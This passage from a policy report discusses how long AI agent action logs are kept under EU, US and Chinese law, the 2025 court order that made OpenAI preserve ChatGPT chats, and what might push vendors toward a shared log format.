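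How long to keep the entries is a setting, and different laws pull it in opposite directions:

| Log | Shortest period required | Limit on keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent in the EU | Six months, from December 2027 | No longer than its purpose needs |
| Grocery agent in the EU | None under the AI Act | No longer than its purpose needs |
| Agent that writes to a US stockbroker's clients | Three years for business communications | No general federal limit |
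| Network logs of an online service in China | Six months | Shortest time the purpose needs, for personal data |

Bradford's theory assumes that one government's rule is the strictest, but here none is. Keeping everything for three years would satisfy the American rule but would probably break the GDPR if the entries were a European's grocery orders. Six months would be too short for the stockbroker. A firm serving all these customers will probably build one system with an adjustable retention period and set the period separately for each country and customer.

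The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they seem to. Article 19, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" the law on personal data, provides otherwise. The GDPR allows firms to process data that a legal duty requires them to keep, and the right to deletion doesn't override such a duty. A firm with a high-risk system is therefore fairly safe keeping its logs for the first six months. After that, or if its agent isn't high-risk, it needs its own reason to keep them, such as the time that customers have to dispute a payment.

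Agents make the privacy problem harder because their logs contain other people's data. If an agent searches a user's messages for a friend's flight number, the friend's message may end up in the log without the friend's consent. A full log is also a tempting target for hackers because it gathers data from many apps in one place.

Engineers can reduce the tension between keeping audit logs and deleting personal data by encrypting the personal content and storing it apart from the record of the action. The log then records only, for example, that account 7731 placed an order at 18:42, with a hash of the details. Deleting the encryption key makes the details unreadable without breaking the chain of hashes, but afterward nobody can find out from the log what the agent ordered. The remaining entry may still count as personal data if the firm can link the account number to a person.

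### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A 2025 US court order showed how easily a regional retention setting can be overridden. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise have deleted.

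The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it, and as issued it made no exception for European users. OpenAI objected, but a higher judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and did not affect customers of OpenAI's programming interface whose contracts barred it from storing their data. A customer's contract therefore gave more protection than a European address did. A firm that deletes its European agent logs after 30 days could likewise have to keep them if a court in its home country ordered it to.

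The case involved chat text, not logs of an agent's actions, and it is only one dispute. But it gives firms a reason to record less, since a court can't order them to hand over entries they never wrote. That would raise G for detailed logs, particularly for firms that expect to be sued.

### Who gets logs, and at what price

Businesses have had much better logs than consumers. In 2025 Anthropic offered audit logs to administrators on Claude's Enterprise plan, and OpenAI let ChatGPT Enterprise customers export records to their own compliance software. Both companies negotiated prices with these customers. Microsoft 365 Copilot cost $30 per user per month on top of an office subscription, and Microsoft recorded its use in the same audit system as email and documents.

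Microsoft kept standard audit records for 180 days, and customers on more expensive plans could keep them longer. The AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, which is always at least 181 days, so a European employer that used this default for such a system would fall short by a day or more. Microsoft could easily lengthen the default for everyone, or just for customers in the EU.

Individuals mostly got a history of their conversations. Google's Gemini deleted that history after 18 months unless the user chose another period. Claude Code kept detailed transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so a programmer could check which commands had run. For most people, though, a chat history is a poor substitute for a log, because it may show that the agent reported buying milk, but not what it sent to the supermarket or what the user saw before tapping "confirm".

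Consumers arguably need the log more than businesses do. If Google holds a user responsible for a mistaken purchase, the user can't show without a record that they approved two litres of milk and the agent ordered 20. Europeans can use the GDPR to ask a firm for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the firm normally has to provide it within a month. That only helps if the firm made the log entry and hasn't deleted it.

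### What would make logs spread

A shared format would make logs more useful to customers and cheaper for suppliers to provide. If five agent makers each use their own format and eight monitoring programs must read them all, engineers need to write 40 converters. With one format, each maker and each program needs only one converter, or 13 in total. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has been developing common names for fields such as the agent, the tool and the model. Claude Code can already export its records through it. Like the Model Context Protocol, such a format works best if everyone uses the same version, so a firm would have little reason to create a separate European version.

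Customer demand probably matters more than the law. A bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York will want the same log from both, and it can refuse to buy an agent that doesn't provide one. An insurer could also encourage firms to keep logs by charging them less for cover. If a firm pays $50,000 a year to insure against its agents' mistakes, and a 10% discount requires logs that cost $2,000 a year to run, it saves $3,000 a year by keeping them. An insurer would offer the discount only if logs helped it settle claims or avoid paying false ones, and it has little evidence about that while agents are this new.

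Auditors could also encourage suppliers to log approvals, because they can't check a control that leaves no record. If they ask for the approval field in every audit, suppliers will include it as standard, even for customers outside the EU. But this pressure applies to products that businesses buy. Consumers have no auditors and can't negotiate contracts, so a free shopping agent may have no log while the paid version for companies has a detailed one.

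Governments could close that gap by asking for the same few fields in each log entry. The time, the account, the tool and the result are the easiest to agree on, because they help with both security and disputes and reveal less than the full inputs. A rule requiring a firm to store complete inputs inside one country would be harder to combine with other countries' rules. The firm could still use one format everywhere, but it would have to store entries in different places, and some governments might object to how much the entries contain.
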